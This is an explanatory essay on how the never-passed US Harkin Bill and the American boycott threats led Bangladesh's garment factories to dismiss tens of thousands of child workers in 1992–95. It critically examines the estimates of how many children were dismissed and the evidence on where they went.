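# Unintended consequences of boycotts and import bans against child labour in export industries

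## What would the US bill have banned, and what work did children do in Bangladesh's garment factories?

In 1992 and 1993 the US Congress considered the Child Labor Deterrence Act, a bill to ban imports made by children. Most people call it the Harkin Bill, after its Senate sponsor, Tom Harkin of Iowa. It never became law, and people remember it mainly for its effect on Bangladesh. Garment factories there sold more than half their output to American buyers, and factory owners, fearing for those sales, dismissed tens of thousands of child workers. *The State of the World's Children 1997*, the yearly report of the UN children's agency UNICEF, called the episode "a classic case of good motives gone wrong" (Bellamy, 1997). Whether that verdict is fair depends on where the children went and what they would otherwise have been doing.

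### What counts as child labour

Only some of the work children do counts as child labour. The usual standard is the 1973 Convention 138 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. It sets the general minimum age for employment at the age when compulsory schooling ends, and no lower than 15. A country with a weak economy and too few schools may initially set the minimum at 14. Children can do light work from 13, or from 12 in those poorer countries. The Convention doesn't define light work exactly, but the work must not harm a child's health or development or interfere with school. The minimum age is 18 for work likely to endanger health, safety or morals.

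The U.S. Department of Labor's *By the Sweat and Toil of Children* (1994), a congressionally mandated survey of export industries, used the Convention's definition of child labour. UNICEF judged children's work by its effect on the child. By that standard, a newspaper round before school is harmless, bonded labour (a child working off a parent's debt) is intolerable, and much of children's work falls between the two.

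Foreigners who object to child labour have two main ways of refusing its products. An import ban is a law that customs officers enforce at the border, while a boycott is an organised refusal by consumers or companies to buy, which needs no law. Both directly affect only the export sector, meaning the firms that produce for foreign buyers.

### The terms of the bill

Donald Pease, a Democratic congressman from Ohio, introduced forerunners of Harkin's bill in the House in May 1989 and November 1991. Harkin introduced his version in the Senate in August 1992, too late in the session for it to pass. He reintroduced it in March 1993, while George Brown of California sponsored a companion bill in the House. Harkin tried again in 1995, 1997 and 1999, but none of the House or Senate bills passed.

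The 1993 Senate bill was the one pending when Bangladesh's garment factories dismissed most of their children. *The Child Labor Deterrence Act* (Kelleher, 1994), a law-journal note, describes its provisions. The bill defined a child as anyone under 15. The Secretary of Labor would identify foreign industries that used child labour to make goods for export to the United States, drawing on information from the ILO and human rights organisations. Anyone could petition to have an industry identified, and the Secretary would then have 90 days to investigate and decide whether to go further. US customs would have to refuse manufactured goods from any industry the Secretary identified. Minerals counted as manufactured even if a mine had only washed or crushed them.

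The bill would have treated an article as a product of child labour if even one child helped make it while working for pay or keep, in conditions close to servitude, or at serious risk to health. Importers who violated the ban would have faced civil penalties of up to $25,000. Intentional violations would also have carried criminal fines of $10,000 to $35,000, a year in prison, or both.

The bill would have banned imports from a whole industry, not just from the factories that hired children. A factory that employed no children could still ship its goods, but only with adequate certification that no child had made them. This is hard to certify where factories subcontract work to other workshops, and the U.S. Department of Labor found that layers of middlemen between exporter and workshop frequently hid child labour.

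The bill left out farm work and, in most cases, children working for their own families. Kelleher thought this omission very significant because most working children in many developing countries are in one or both groups.

Brown's House version was weaker because it applied only where an industry was also breaking its own country's child labour laws. Kelleher found this puzzling, since it made the age limit of 15 nearly irrelevant and could punish countries that had passed such laws while sparing those that had not. Bangladesh already prohibited factory work under 14, so both versions would have covered most of the children at issue. The main difference concerned 14-year-olds. A Dhaka factory could lawfully hire them with a medical certificate, but the Senate bill would still have banned the shirts they made.

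Harkin presented the bill as a defence of children. Its text also said that imports made by children should not imperil the jobs of adult workers in developed countries, and governments in developing countries had long regarded such arguments as disguised protectionism. The bill also faced a legal problem under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed world trade. In 1991, a GATT panel ruled against a US ban on Mexican tuna caught in nets that also killed dolphins, reasoning that a country could regulate a product's qualities but not how foreigners made it. By the same reasoning, the US could not ban a shirt because children had helped make it, and Kelleher concluded that the bill would have violated US obligations.

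### How much child labour a ban could reach

The U.S. Department of Labor estimated that export industries in manufacturing and mining employed only a very small share of the world's child workers, "probably less than five percent". Bellamy gave the same figure in nearly the same words, which suggests that both relied on a single estimate. That estimate was also rough. The Department called the statistics on child labour fragmentary and suspect, and totals from the period differed widely. The ILO estimated 100 to 200 million child workers, UNICEF over 250 million, and a limited ILO survey only 73 million aged 10 to 14. The survey missed children under 10, domestic servants and the informal sector, which consists of the unregistered or uninspected workshops, homes, farms and street trades where most working children are.

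In Bangladesh also, only a small share of working children appears to have made garments. The country's 1990 labour force survey counted 5.7 million working children aged 10 to 14, and another estimate was 15 million. Estimates of the number making garments varied, but one of them, 55,000, is about 1 per cent of the lower total. A 1995 study that Bellamy cited found children in more than 300 kinds of job outside the export sector, including breaking stones, making bricks, repairing bicycles, selling goods in the street, picking rags and doing housework. The study covered only cities, so it left out farm work.

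### The garment industry

Bangladesh's garment industry began in 1977, grew quickly after 1983, and by the early 1990s supplied most of the country's exports. It made shirts, trousers, jackets and T-shirts, almost entirely for export. A US ban would have taken away its largest customer. Sales to the United States came to nearly $750 million in 1993 and, by Bellamy's figures, about $900 million in 1994, or 60 per cent of what the industry produced.

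By one estimate, the industry had 1,500 factories and over 700,000 workers, at least three-quarters of them women. Factory representatives in Dhaka more often said that 1,800 factories were registered with the employers' body, the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), that about 1,000 of these were producing, and that about 300 were industry leaders. BGMEA administered export quotas, which capped how much clothing could go to particular foreign markets, so owners who wanted to ship to America had good reason to stay on good terms with it. Its president in 1994, Redwan Ahmed, was also a member of parliament.

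None of these counts included the growing number of subcontractors that operated alongside the registered factories and took in work from the bigger firms. The authorities often neither noticed nor regulated them. The Asian-American Free Labor Institute (AAFLI), an arm of the US union federation AFL-CIO that organised and surveyed garment workers in Bangladesh, estimated in 1994 that most of the industry's remaining child workers were in subcontracting.

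### What the children did

Much of the evidence on the children's work comes from AAFLI's study of 143 factories, which the U.S. Department of Labor used heavily. AAFLI was not neutral, since American labour organisations had campaigned for the bill. It also published the study in 1994, after the factories had dismissed most of their child workers, so the findings may not describe the industry at its peak. But a Department official visited Dhaka in May 1994 and saw some of the same things first-hand.

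Khair's academic survey, *Female Children in the Labour Market* (2002), reports interviews with 507 girls in the garment factories, 33 parents or guardians and 62 employers. The data are older than the book, and come from her 1995 doctoral thesis. The girls had no birth certificates, so Khair estimated their ages by asking what they remembered of events such as the 1988 floods. She judged 507 of nearly 600 girls to be 14 or younger, so some of the 507 were old enough to work legally, at least on paper. The survey does not cover boys, who made up about 40 per cent of the child workers by AAFLI's count, or children who had already lost their jobs.

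The two accounts agree on the tasks. Adults cut the cloth and ran most of the sewing machines. Children trimmed loose threads from finished garments, brought things to the machine operators and ironers, carried pieces between stations, and packed. Khair found a few underage girls working at the machines. She found no children doing heavy or plainly dangerous tasks, and thought claims that they did were largely unfounded. The girls complained of boredom and of aching from standing all day. Their eyes burned under the fluorescent lights, and cotton fluff stuck to everything.

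Children worked adult hours. AAFLI found that they typically worked 10 to 14 hours a day, with half of Friday off, and the Department's official saw time cards showing young girls at work from 7:30 or 8 in the morning until 10 at night. Just over half of the girls in Khair's study said they worked twelve hours. Before a shipping deadline they might stay until three in the morning and be due back at nine. Nearly all said overtime was compulsory. Trimming thread might count as light work if a 13-year-old did it for an hour or two after class, but not for twelve hours a day. Of the 507 girls, 502 were out of school.

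AAFLI put the usual pay at 300 to 500 taka a month, about $8 to $13 at the time. Ironers and machine operators earned 750 to 1,800 taka. Factories often paid wages two to four weeks late and rarely paid extra for overtime, and supervisors docked a day's pay for talking. Khair found wages of 300 to 400 taka, when the legal minimum for an unskilled garment worker was 627.

Parents and girls gave different accounts of how much of these wages went to the family. Nearly 88 per cent of the parents and guardians said their children handed over everything they earned, but only 17 per cent of the girls said their parents had the use of all of it. Another 39 per cent of the girls said they spent the money on themselves, and the rest said they shared it. Family relations may have influenced both groups' answers. Still, almost all the girls who had left school told Khair that their families needed their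 income to survive.

AAFLI found that very few of the children it interviewed had a parent, brother or sister in the same factory, and American officials watched children walking to work by themselves, carrying lunch tins and time cards. The Bangladeshi government told the Department of Labor that women brought their children, especially daughters, to the factory because nobody at home could look after them. That explanation had some basis, since some mothers told Khair they were afraid to leave a girl alone in the slum, but it was not generally true.

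The worst danger was probably the building. Many factories occupied rented blocks built as housing, often with one narrow staircase and no back stairs in case of fire. Managers locked the doors. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, the locked gate was often the only way in or out, and sometimes nobody with a key was nearby. Employers told Khair they locked the doors to stop workers smuggling out imported cloth.

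Nearly all of this was already illegal. Depending on the reading, Bangladesh's statutes set the minimum working age anywhere from 12 to 16, but the Factories Act of 1965 clearly barred children under 14 from factories. It limited older children and adolescents to five hours a day, between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., and forbade locking the exits. The fine for breaking the rules on young workers was at most 1,000 taka, about $26, or two to three months of one child's wages. There were few factory inspectors, and according to Khair, a bribe would satisfy them. When the Department's official asked for records of inspections, prosecutions or convictions, the Labour Ministry could not supply any. The penalty in Harkin's bill was $25,000, roughly a thousand times the Bangladeshi fine, though it would have applied to importers in America rather than factory owners in Dhaka.

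Still, the girls wanted these jobs. When Khair asked which sector they would choose if they were not already working, 445 of the 507 named the garment factory and one chose domestic service. The girls already worked in factories, which likely biased their answers, but they gave specific reasons. Factory work paid something, overtime could bring a little more, they had company, and they could go home at the end of the day. A servant was at her employers' call at all hours, often for little or no pay, and the girls had heard stories of beatings and worse. One 14-year-old was sure the fluff would give them all cancer, but she still thought the factory was better than anywhere else.

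## How did a bill that never passed lead factories to dismiss children?

Factories in Bangladesh dismissed children in several waves between late 1992 and 1995. No bill was pending in Congress when the first children lost their jobs. Michael Nielsen's 2005 article in *International Affairs*, the source of many of the dates, begins with Harkin's bill. Television, American retail chains and a planned boycott then kept up the pressure.

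### The first dismissals

When Harkin introduced the *Child Labor Deterrence Act* on 5 August 1992, Bangladesh was not the obvious target. According to the Congressional Record index, a newspaper article entered with his speech was about boys working at looms in India. But the US embassy in Dhaka warned the garment industry about the bill, and on 14 November, according to Nielsen, BGMEA wrote to its members.

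On 22 December the American network NBC broadcast a *Dateline* report on the retail chain Wal-Mart. According to *Time* magazine, a reporter had gone undercover to show that Wal-Mart was selling clothes made by children in Bangladesh, despite its denials. The programme also accused the company of hanging foreign-made clothes on racks marked "Made in the USA", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Other News* (1992). Hours before the broadcast, Wal-Mart's chief executive, David Glass, apologised for the signs. His earlier interview with NBC had gone badly, although *Time* noted that he'd had two months to rehearse. About twelve years later, NBC's *Human cost behind bargain shopping* reported that the embarrassed American companies had vowed to stop using child labour.

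Nielsen dates the first reported dismissals, of about 5,000 children, to that December. Dhaka newspapers of 31 December, which the U.S. Department of Labor later listed, show how quickly alarm spread. One reported that BGMEA was warning its members of "dire consequences" if they employed children, and another said that 50,000 child workers might lose their jobs.

It is hard to tell which threat these first owners were reacting to. Harkin's 1992 bill had lapsed, but he might introduce another, and Wal-Mart could move its orders elsewhere without waiting for a law. BGMEA had written to its members more than five weeks before the broadcast, so television can't have started the alarm. Most likely the bill made the industry nervous, and the programme then showed owners how bad publicity could hurt a customer.

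### The mass dismissals of 1993

Harkin reintroduced the bill on 18 March 1993. According to the economist Debapriya Bhattacharya (1996) in *International Trade, Social Labelling and Developing Countries*, the public argument in Bangladesh began when the government and factory owners denied that children worked in the industry, or said that very few did. Trade unions and human rights groups admitted that children worked there but distrusted the Americans' motives. In a joint statement that August, several of them blamed an "international conspiracy of the protectionist lobbies".

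Bhattacharya reports that two large American chains, Wal-Mart and K-Mart, also pushed their vendors in Bangladesh to introduce a "child labor free" label. He doesn't date this precisely, but he connects it to the boycott campaign, which peaked in 1995.

People warned of the harm before the worst of it happened. In May 1993 a news agency reported that UNICEF opposed abolishing child labour quickly. In early September a Dhaka weekly published an article arguing that Harkin's law would do Bangladesh's working children more harm than good. That same month BGMEA said it intended to set up schools for the child workers with the ILO, UNICEF and the Ministry of Labour.

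The factories dismissed most of the children even though the bill had not passed. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, this happened in the autumn of 1993 because employers feared the bill's "imminent passage". The department gives an estimate of 50,000 dismissals, which should be treated with caution. A UNICEF worker told Shahidul Alam, the Bangladeshi photographer and journalist who wrote *Thank You Mr. Harkin, Sir!*, that the jobs "went overnight".

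The bill was not about to pass, but factory owners in Dhaka had no good way of judging that. They had heard from the embassy and from their own association, and the government had told them to stop using child labour. Waiting to see what Congress did would have put more than half of their sales at risk.

### Promises and denials in 1994

In April 1994 BGMEA stated for the record that "at the moment there is no child labor in our garment factories". But on 14 May its president, Redwan Ahmed, told a visiting U.S. Department of Labor official that there were 8,000 to 10,000 children, or 1 per cent of the workforce. Bangladesh's Foreign Secretary told the same official that day that there were none. American officials who went into factories thought that between 5 and 20 per cent of the workers were under 14.

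Ahmed had also announced plans for seven schools or training centres and seven clinics or hospitals for garment workers. On 4 July 1994 BGMEA opened the first, a small school and clinic in Dhaka, and promised at the opening to remove every child from the garment factories by 31 October. The school was too small to take them all. Bhattacharya says the announcement showed "cruel indifference", and that local charities, the ILO and UNICEF expressed grave concern about what would happen to the children. BGMEA then postponed the deadline.

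By that autumn both sides were saying in public that the bill had changed the industry. On 21 September AAFLI, the American union body that had surveyed the factories, arranged for a former garment worker named Nazma Akhter to testify before a Senate subcommittee. In the U.S. Senate's record of the hearing, *Child Labor and the New Global Marketplace*, a witness from Dhaka who had started full-time factory work at 11 credits progress exclusively to the bill. In October, according to Alam, the garment employers said in a press release that 50,000 children had lost their jobs because of it. Neither side was neutral, since AAFLI wanted to show that pressure worked and the employers wanted to show that it hurt children, but they agreed that the bill had caused the change.

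Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994. Harkin, a Democrat, kept reintroducing his bill, but factory owners now had much less reason to fear an import ban.

### The boycott threat of 1995

The threat of a consumer boycott, which did not depend on Congress, replaced the threat of the bill. The Child Labor Coalition, an American umbrella group of 40 national organisations, said it would launch the boycott in July 1995 unless Bangladesh's garment factories stopped using child labour. BGMEA had been negotiating with American officials since late 1994. The talks produced a draft agreement for BGMEA to sign with AAFLI, UNICEF, a Bangladeshi research centre and an American-Bangladeshi business forum, and BGMEA's executive committee accepted it.

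The members rejected the draft agreement at an extraordinary general meeting on 17 May 1995. According to Nielsen, 311 of 352 voted against it. Bhattacharya reports that their main objection was to a clause that would have let non-governmental organisations inspect the factories. AAFLI, which was to be a party to the agreement, also organised garment workers, so owners who faced no effective unions would have had reasons unrelated to children to keep it out.

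AAFLI responded by accusing BGMEA of bad faith and announcing that it would go ahead with the boycott alongside the Coalition. BGMEA answered that it had only helped to draft the text and had always said its members would have to approve it. Within days it was willing to resume talks if it could deal with the ILO and UNICEF instead of the non-governmental organisations. On 29 May the US embassy, UNICEF, the ILO and the business forum agreed to seek a solution by revising the text. They had a new draft by 12 June. BGMEA's executive committee approved it on 20 June, subject to minor clarifications, and the government agreed two days later with small amendments. BGMEA, UNICEF and the ILO signed on 4 July 1995. AAFLI was no longer a party, and the ILO would do the monitoring.

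Bhattacharya argues that American campaigners did more to cause the crisis than the prospect of a law did. This is convincing for 1995, because the bill was making no progress and BGMEA gave in less than two weeks after AAFLI renewed the boycott threat. It explains the autumn of 1993 less well, because the bill was pending then and the boycott deadline was nearly two years away.

He also dates the mass dismissals differently. Immediately after signing the agreement, he says, owners sacked more than 40,000 children to limit what they would owe under it. This is hard to reconcile with the Department of Labor's report that most of the children had gone by the end of 1993, and his figure may come from subtraction. He estimated that 50,000 to 55,000 children worked in the industry in 1994–95 by applying the share of child workers in a 1991 survey to the larger workforce of the later years, which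 assumes that owners hadn't dismissed them in between. The survey under the agreement then found about 12,300. The difference is roughly 40,000, but it doesn't show when the children left.

Owners had a motive to dismiss children before the survey teams counted them, because they would then have less to do afterwards. The agreement provided school places for the children the teams registered. Alam reports that few owners admitted to employing any children and that many children lost their jobs before registration began.

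### Why dismissal was the easy response

The penalty would have fallen on every exporter, including those that employed no children. The same 1991 survey found that child workers were concentrated in about a fifth of the sector. Most owners therefore stood to lose much more if a minority of factories kept employing children than if the children were dismissed. BGMEA represented all of these owners, which gave it a reason to press the minority, and administering the export quotas gave it some means of doing so. The government also had a reason to act, since garments earned about 63 per cent of the country's export income by 1994–95.

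One owner told Alam that the industry should have called the Americans' bluff, because it sold the United States 150 million shirts a year and without them a $12 shirt at K-Mart would have cost $24. He overrated the industry's strength, since Bangladesh was only the seventh-largest supplier of clothing to the American market, with a little over 3 per cent of it by quantity. In May 1995 AAFLI reasonably answered the charge of protectionism by arguing that a ban would not bring sewing jobs back to America, because buyers would go to India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka or Vietnam. The owners were afraid of losing their buyers in just this way.

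Replacing the children, by contrast, cost very little. Two-thirds of the children in the 1991 survey were helpers to sewing machine operators and another 15 per cent were finishing helpers. These were the lowest-paid jobs in the factory. AAFLI said that a typical adult garment worker earned about $22.50 a month and a child about $12.50, so replacing a child with an adult at that wage cost an extra $10 a month. Labour made up only about 12 per cent of the cost of a garment, and most of the rest was cloth. Replacing all the children with adults would have raised total costs by about 0.7 per cent in a factory where one worker in eight was a child, and by about 2 per cent where a third were children. The real increase was probably smaller, because the typical adult wage also reflects the pay of machine operators, who earned more than helpers.

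The factories had hired children because it saved a little money and, until 1992, carried almost no risk. Managers also valued obedience. One told Alam that "ten- to twelve-year-olds are the best" because they were easier to control.

These advantages remained after the threat arrived, which is why some children stayed. A factory that kept a few children got all of the benefit, while the risk of a ban or boycott was spread over the whole industry. But it had to avoid being caught. A girl whom Alam calls Saleha told him that when foreign buyers came she had hidden under tables, been locked in the toilet, or spent two or three hours on the roof in the sun. Other children said they had lost their jobs because they "didn't make the size". Hardly anyone had a birth certificate, so a tall 12-year-old was safer to employ than a small 14-year-old, who might well be small because she was malnourished.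 A production manager at another factory mostly turned children away, but said he sometimes took the risk if a child was in a really bad way.

Owners could dismiss children at no cost. Bhattacharya says that factory workers had no trade union rights, and the U.S. Department of Labor found that child workers had no grievance procedure. Workers needed an identity card, signed daily by a supervisor, to collect their wages. Some factories called children apprentices or helpers for months and never issued them cards. These children had no proof that they had worked there, and those under 14 could not legally work there anyway. Without unions, the workers also had no say in the negotiations.

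### The threat of dismissal as a bargaining tool

Nielsen argues that employers also used the threat of dismissals as a bargaining tool. After the first dismissals shocked people, anyone who cared about the remaining children had a reason to accommodate the owners. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, international and non-governmental organisations pressed the industry after the autumn of 1993 to keep the children it still employed, to allow time to set up help for them. UNICEF and others therefore needed favours from employers who were breaking the law.

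This helps explain BGMEA's promise in July 1994 to remove every child in under four months. American buyers heard the pledge as compliance, while UNICEF and the ILO heard a warning that thousands more children would soon be out of work unless somebody found them schools and the money to pay for them. BGMEA could then put off the deadline and appear reasonable. The October press release blaming the Harkin Bill for 50,000 lost jobs also helped the factory owners, by shifting responsibility for the dismissals from them to a senator in Washington. None of this proves that the owners planned it from the start. They were afraid of losing their largest market, though they could also have seen the advantage.

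Factories had an alternative to dismissing the children. In December 1992, as the first dismissals began, AAFLI, which later backed the boycott, proposed schooling for the child workers. A Dhaka newspaper reported on 31 December that AAFLI and BGMEA were going to solve the problem together. That was about nine months before the mass dismissals and two and a half years before the agreement that finally put schooling into practice. But schools needed money, teachers and some way of keeping track of the children, and nobody was obliged to provide them. An owner who dismissed his child workers could truthfully tell a buyer the next day that his factory was free of child labour.

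Nobody required factories to show what had become of the children they dismissed. The certificate in Harkin's bill and the label that Wal-Mart and K-Mart wanted both concerned only whether a child had made the goods. When the Department of Labor published its report in July 1994, most of a year after the mass dismissals, no one had studied where the children had gone.

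## How many children were dismissed, and where did they go?

Most accounts of the episode say that factories dismissed 50,000 children, and many add that the children ended up in worse work, including prostitution. Both claims come from a handful of sources, some of which repeat one another almost word for word. Factories certainly dismissed a great many children, and some probably ended up in worse work, but the numbers are much harder to establish.

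### How many children worked in the industry?

While preparing its 1994 report, the U.S. Department of Labor gathered conflicting estimates of how many children made garments in Bangladesh, from none, according to the Foreign Secretary, to more than a quarter of a million. Where someone gave only a percentage, the table shows in brackets the equivalent number for a workforce of 700,000, though estimates of the workforce ranged from 600,000 to 800,000.

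| Date | Who gave the estimate | Children in the industry |
|---|---|---|
| January 1993 | *The Daily Star*, a Dhaka newspaper | 55,000 |
| May 1993 | Rolf Carriere, a UNICEF representative | about 50,000 |
| August 1993 | Farida Akhtar, executive director of Srama Bikesh Kendra, a Bangladeshi organisation | a quarter of workers (175,000) |
| May 1994 | Redwan Ahmed, president of BGMEA | 1 per cent, or 8,000 to 10,000 |
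| May 1994 | Shoaib Ahmad, the government's Joint Secretary for Export | 2 to 3 per cent (14,000 to 21,000) |
| 1994 | American officials who visited factories | 5 to 20 per cent (35,000 to 140,000) |
| June 1994 | International Confederation of Free Trade Unions | 20 to 40 per cent (140,000 to 280,000) |
| July 1994 | AAFLI | 25,000 to 30,000, mostly in subcontracting |

Several of these people had reason to prefer a high or low figure. Ahmed spoke for employers who wanted American buyers to believe that the problem was almost over. A senior Labour Ministry official supported his figure, but Shoaib Ahmad, whom the Americans interviewed two days after Ahmed, gave a figure two or three times as high. The union confederation published its estimate just as it was launching a campaign against child labour, so a high figure suited it. A high figure could also help opponents of the Harkin Bill,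 because it meant that more children stood to lose their jobs. Akhtar's estimate appeared in a newspaper article headlined "Harkin Bill a Reflection of Protectionism", and Carriere gave his in a news report about UNICEF's opposition to abolishing child labour quickly.

They also counted different groups of children. The American officials meant workers under 14, while Khair included girls of 14. A study by three Bangladeshi researchers in November 1993 found that most of the child workers were girls and that the children's average age was just over 13. With so many children close to the legal limit, counting the 14-year-olds could change the total a good deal. Including subcontractors could also change it, since BGMEA's president was speaking for an association of registered factories, while AAFLI thought most of the remaining children worked in smaller workshops.

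Factory records would not have shown reliably how many children were dismissed. Khair found that factories left children off their registers, which made it easier for inspectors to overlook them. False age certificates, usually obtained by bribing a doctor, became common only after the Harkin Bill began to affect the industry, so some 13-year-olds who seemed to have left may still have been working there under a false age. Factory visits were not much more reliable, because managers hid children from foreigners.

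Some of the estimates cannot be reconciled. According to the Department of Labor, factories had dismissed about three-quarters of the children by the end of 1993. The union confederation reported that children were still 20 per cent of the workforce in June 1994. If both were right, and adults had taken the dismissed children's jobs, children must have been about 80 per cent of the workforce before the dismissals, which nobody has suggested. The confederation may have been using information from before the dismissals, or it may simply have been wrong.

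### Where the figure of 50,000 came from

Sources used the figure of 50,000 for three different things between December 1992 and July 1994. The earliest use in the Department of Labor's footnotes is a headline in *The Daily Star* of 31 December 1992, where it is the number of child workers in the garment factories who might lose their jobs. In May 1993 Carriere used it for the number of children the industry employed. In its July 1994 report the Department used it for the number of children that factories had dismissed the previous autumn.

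There may have been good evidence for the last of these figures, but the Department didn't give it. Its section on Bangladesh has more than 40 footnotes, which usually make clear who supplied a number and when, but none gives a source for the 50,000 dismissals. The only source it gives for the estimate that three-quarters of the children had gone is "observers".

Later sources add little. BGMEA's press release of October 1994 gave the same number three months after the date on the Department's report. By then BGMEA had an interest in a large number, although in May it had wanted the number of children in its factories to look small. In December 1996 Bellamy repeated both the 50,000 and the 75 per cent in a sentence that closely follows the Department's, so her report is not independent confirmation.

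If the 50,000 children dismissed were 75 per cent of the total, then about 67,000 had worked in the industry and about 17,000 remained. That total is within Bellamy's estimate that the factories had employed between 50,000 and 75,000 children under 14 in 1992, but it is higher than both estimates of around 50,000 from the first half of 1993. If Carriere was right that the industry employed only about 50,000 children, then dismissing 50,000 would have left none, but some plainly remained.

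Perhaps the 50,000 and the 75 per cent came from different people, and the Department combined them. If the industry had employed 50,000 children and dismissed three-quarters of them, 37,500 would have lost their jobs. This is only a guess, but it would explain why 50,000 kept appearing with different meanings.

### What the later counts can tell us

Nobody counted the children properly until 1995, when survey teams visited the factories under the July agreement. Bellamy reports that they surveyed 1,821 factories, found children in half of them, and counted 10,500 children in all. New Tactics' *Phasing Out Child Labor in the Garment Industry* says the first survey covered about 2,100 factories and found children in 42.5 per cent of them. Both versions imply that roughly 900 factories employed children. Perhaps the teams visited 2,100 factories and found only 1,821 in operation. Either way,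 the factories that employed children had about 12 each on average.

The survey found fewer than the 17,000 children who should have remained after the dismissals of 1993. Its count is closer to 12,500, and Bhattacharya's figure of about 12,300 for the same survey is closer still. This only weakly supports the lower estimate of 37,500 dismissals, because the survey took place almost two years later. By then many of the children had turned 14, factories had hired others, and some owners had dismissed children before the survey teams arrived. The teams also visited only BGMEA member factories, so they would have missed children working for unregistered subcontractors.

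AAFLI's 1994 estimate of 25,000 to 30,000 children did include subcontractors. If that many were still in the industry after factories had dismissed 50,000, it had once employed 75,000 to 80,000, and about two-thirds of them had been dismissed. But AAFLI's figure might include children who had lost a job in a registered factory and then found one in a workshop, and adding the two numbers would count those children twice.

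The U.S. Department of Labor's *Mainstreaming the Verification and Monitoring System for the Elimination of Child Labor* gives a much later total, also larger than 17,000. It credits the project that began in 1995 with withdrawing 27,923 children from BGMEA factories in Dhaka by April 2004. That total is not a count of the children working there at the start, because many could have been hired during the project's almost nine years. Some had not been born in 1993, since the total includes children as young as five.

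We can safely conclude that tens of thousands of children were dismissed. Employers, American officials and UNICEF all accepted a number of that size, although they disagreed about almost everything else. The figure of 50,000 could be right, but only if the industry had employed noticeably more children than the newspaper and UNICEF's representative had thought a few months earlier.

### The study that traced the children

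In July 1994, the Department of Labor had no follow-up study to rely on. It could report only that most of the dismissed children were "widely thought" to have found work in other garment factories, with small unregistered subcontractors, or in other sectors. It did not mention prostitution or say that the new jobs were worse. Some dismissed children may therefore have stayed in the garment industry. AAFLI's finding that most of the remaining children worked in subcontracting fits this account, though some of them may have worked there before the dismissals.

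In December 1996, Bellamy gave the first widely read account of what had happened to the children. She reported that a study sponsored by international organisations had taken "the unusual step of tracing some of these children" and had found some of them in more hazardous situations, working in unsafe workshops for less money or in prostitution.

Bellamy did not name the study or give a reference for it, although her report has well over a hundred notes. It is not known who did the research, when they did it, how many children they traced, or what share they found in each kind of work. The study may well exist, since much of what UNICEF and the ILO wrote in Dhaka at the time was never published. But her sentence alone shows only that the researchers found at least a few children in each kind of work, including prostitution.

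A separate page of the same report, about the 1995 agreement, gives a slightly different account, based on a series of follow-up visits by UNICEF, the ILO and local organisations. The visitors learned that children had looked for new sources of income and found them in "stone-crushing, street hustling and prostitution". This version omits the word "some", so a reader could easily conclude that most of the children went into such work. In several cases, a dismissed child's mother had given up her own job to look after the child. The visits may be the same research as the tracing study, or they may be separate.

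The dismissed children were hard to trace because factories had kept them off the registers, so there was no list from which to draw a sample. Researchers would have had to ask around in the slums or talk to children already working on the streets, and the second method would mostly have found children who had gone into street work. Both methods would have missed children who had left the city. Some of the dismissed children probably had a village to go back to, since nearly 90 per cent of the girls in Khair's survey lived in slums after moving to Dhaka from the countryside. A study could also have undercounted prostitution, because a girl might well hide it from a stranger.

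UNICEF was not a neutral observer. It had opposed abolishing child labour quickly, it was a party to the agreement that put former garment workers into schools, and in the same report Bellamy used the dismissals to argue that sanctions can hurt children. UNICEF and the employers also grew closer. By June 1998, according to the University of Queensland (1998), Susan Bissell, who had managed child labour projects for UNICEF, had become a senior adviser to BGMEA. All this is a reason to want to see the study, though not to think that anyone invented the findings. UNICEF had people in Dhaka who could check, and it would be surprising if no dismissed child had ended up on the streets.

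### What the children told Alam

Alam's interviews are the most vivid evidence of what became of the children, but he spoke to just a few people and did not claim that they were a representative sample.

One of them, a ten-year-old orphan he calls Moyna, had just lost her job in a garment factory. Her wages had supported her and her grandmother, and the two now depended on relatives. She told Alam that boys found new work more easily, and pointed to boys from the garment factories who now worked in welding and bicycle factories. Girls usually stayed at home, doing housework and looking after younger children. He wrote that many "end up getting married simply to ease money problems". When he asked Moyna why foreign buyers objected to child labour, she said that they despised poor people with little education.

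Boys who moved to welding may have faced greater physical danger than they had in the garment factories, where children mostly trimmed, carried and packed. They were also learning a trade. Alam doesn't report what the boys earned or what they thought of the change.

Girls made up about 60 per cent of the child workers. Someone counting children in paid work would have counted a girl who went home to cook and mind babies as a success, even if she was no longer earning and still not in school. Housework could also fill a working week. The Los Angeles Times (1990) cited a government survey which found that an average ten-year-old girl in the countryside worked 40 hours a week in the home while both her parents were out earning.

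The report of early marriage has some independent support. Of the 33 parents and guardians Khair asked, 30 agreed that garment work was an effective way to delay a girl's marriage. They said their daughters would have married long ago without the factory work. They didn't want to lose a daughter's wages, and she could also save for her wedding. So it is plausible that some families married off girls who had lost their jobs. But these parents still had daughters in the factories, so they were talking about what they would have done. Nobody has published a count of the marriages that followed the dismissals.

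Alam's interviews are also weaker evidence about 1993 than they seem. He must have written after October 1996, because he gives 8,067 as the number of children in the special schools, while Bellamy put it at a little over 4,000 that month. If Moyna was ten and had just lost her job when he met her, she would have been about six or seven in the autumn of 1993. Her age might be wrong, but she was probably not among the children fired in the mass dismissals. She described a factory that was still dismissing children at least three years later.

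Factories were also still hiring children. A girl whom Alam calls Sabeena, nearly 14 and tall for her age, had started in a garment factory about 18 months earlier, around the time of the 1995 agreement or after it. She took home 2,200 taka a month (about $52) with overtime, and had become her family's main earner because her father was ill. A boy he calls Shahjahan attended one of the special schools and also worked nine and a half hours a day in a tailor's shop. He was both in school and still in the clothing trade, so a single heading such as "school" or "other work" would be misleading.

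Alam also says the follow-up visits by UNICEF and the ILO found dismissed children crushing stones and hustling on the streets. His wording is very close to Bellamy's, except that he leaves out prostitution. He probably took this from UNICEF, so it doesn't count as a second finding. His own interviews are independent. The boys and girls he interviewed had gone into welding, bicycle-making, housework and marriage.

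### What would the children have been doing otherwise?

To measure how the dismissals affected the children, we would need to know both where they went and what they would have been doing if the factories had kept them. Nobody can observe what would have happened directly, so the usual substitute is a comparison group, in this case similar children in factories that had not dismissed anyone. Researchers could have followed both groups for a few years and compared their work, earnings, schooling and marriages.

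Children left garment factories for ordinary reasons too, such as illness, a quarrel with a supervisor or a family's move across the city, so some of the dismissed children might have ended up breaking stones anyway. Suppose, as an invented example, that a year after the dismissals, 10 out of every 100 dismissed children were breaking stones, compared with 4 out of every 100 children who were not dismissed. The dismissals would then account for 6 of the 10, but neither figure is known for Bangladesh.

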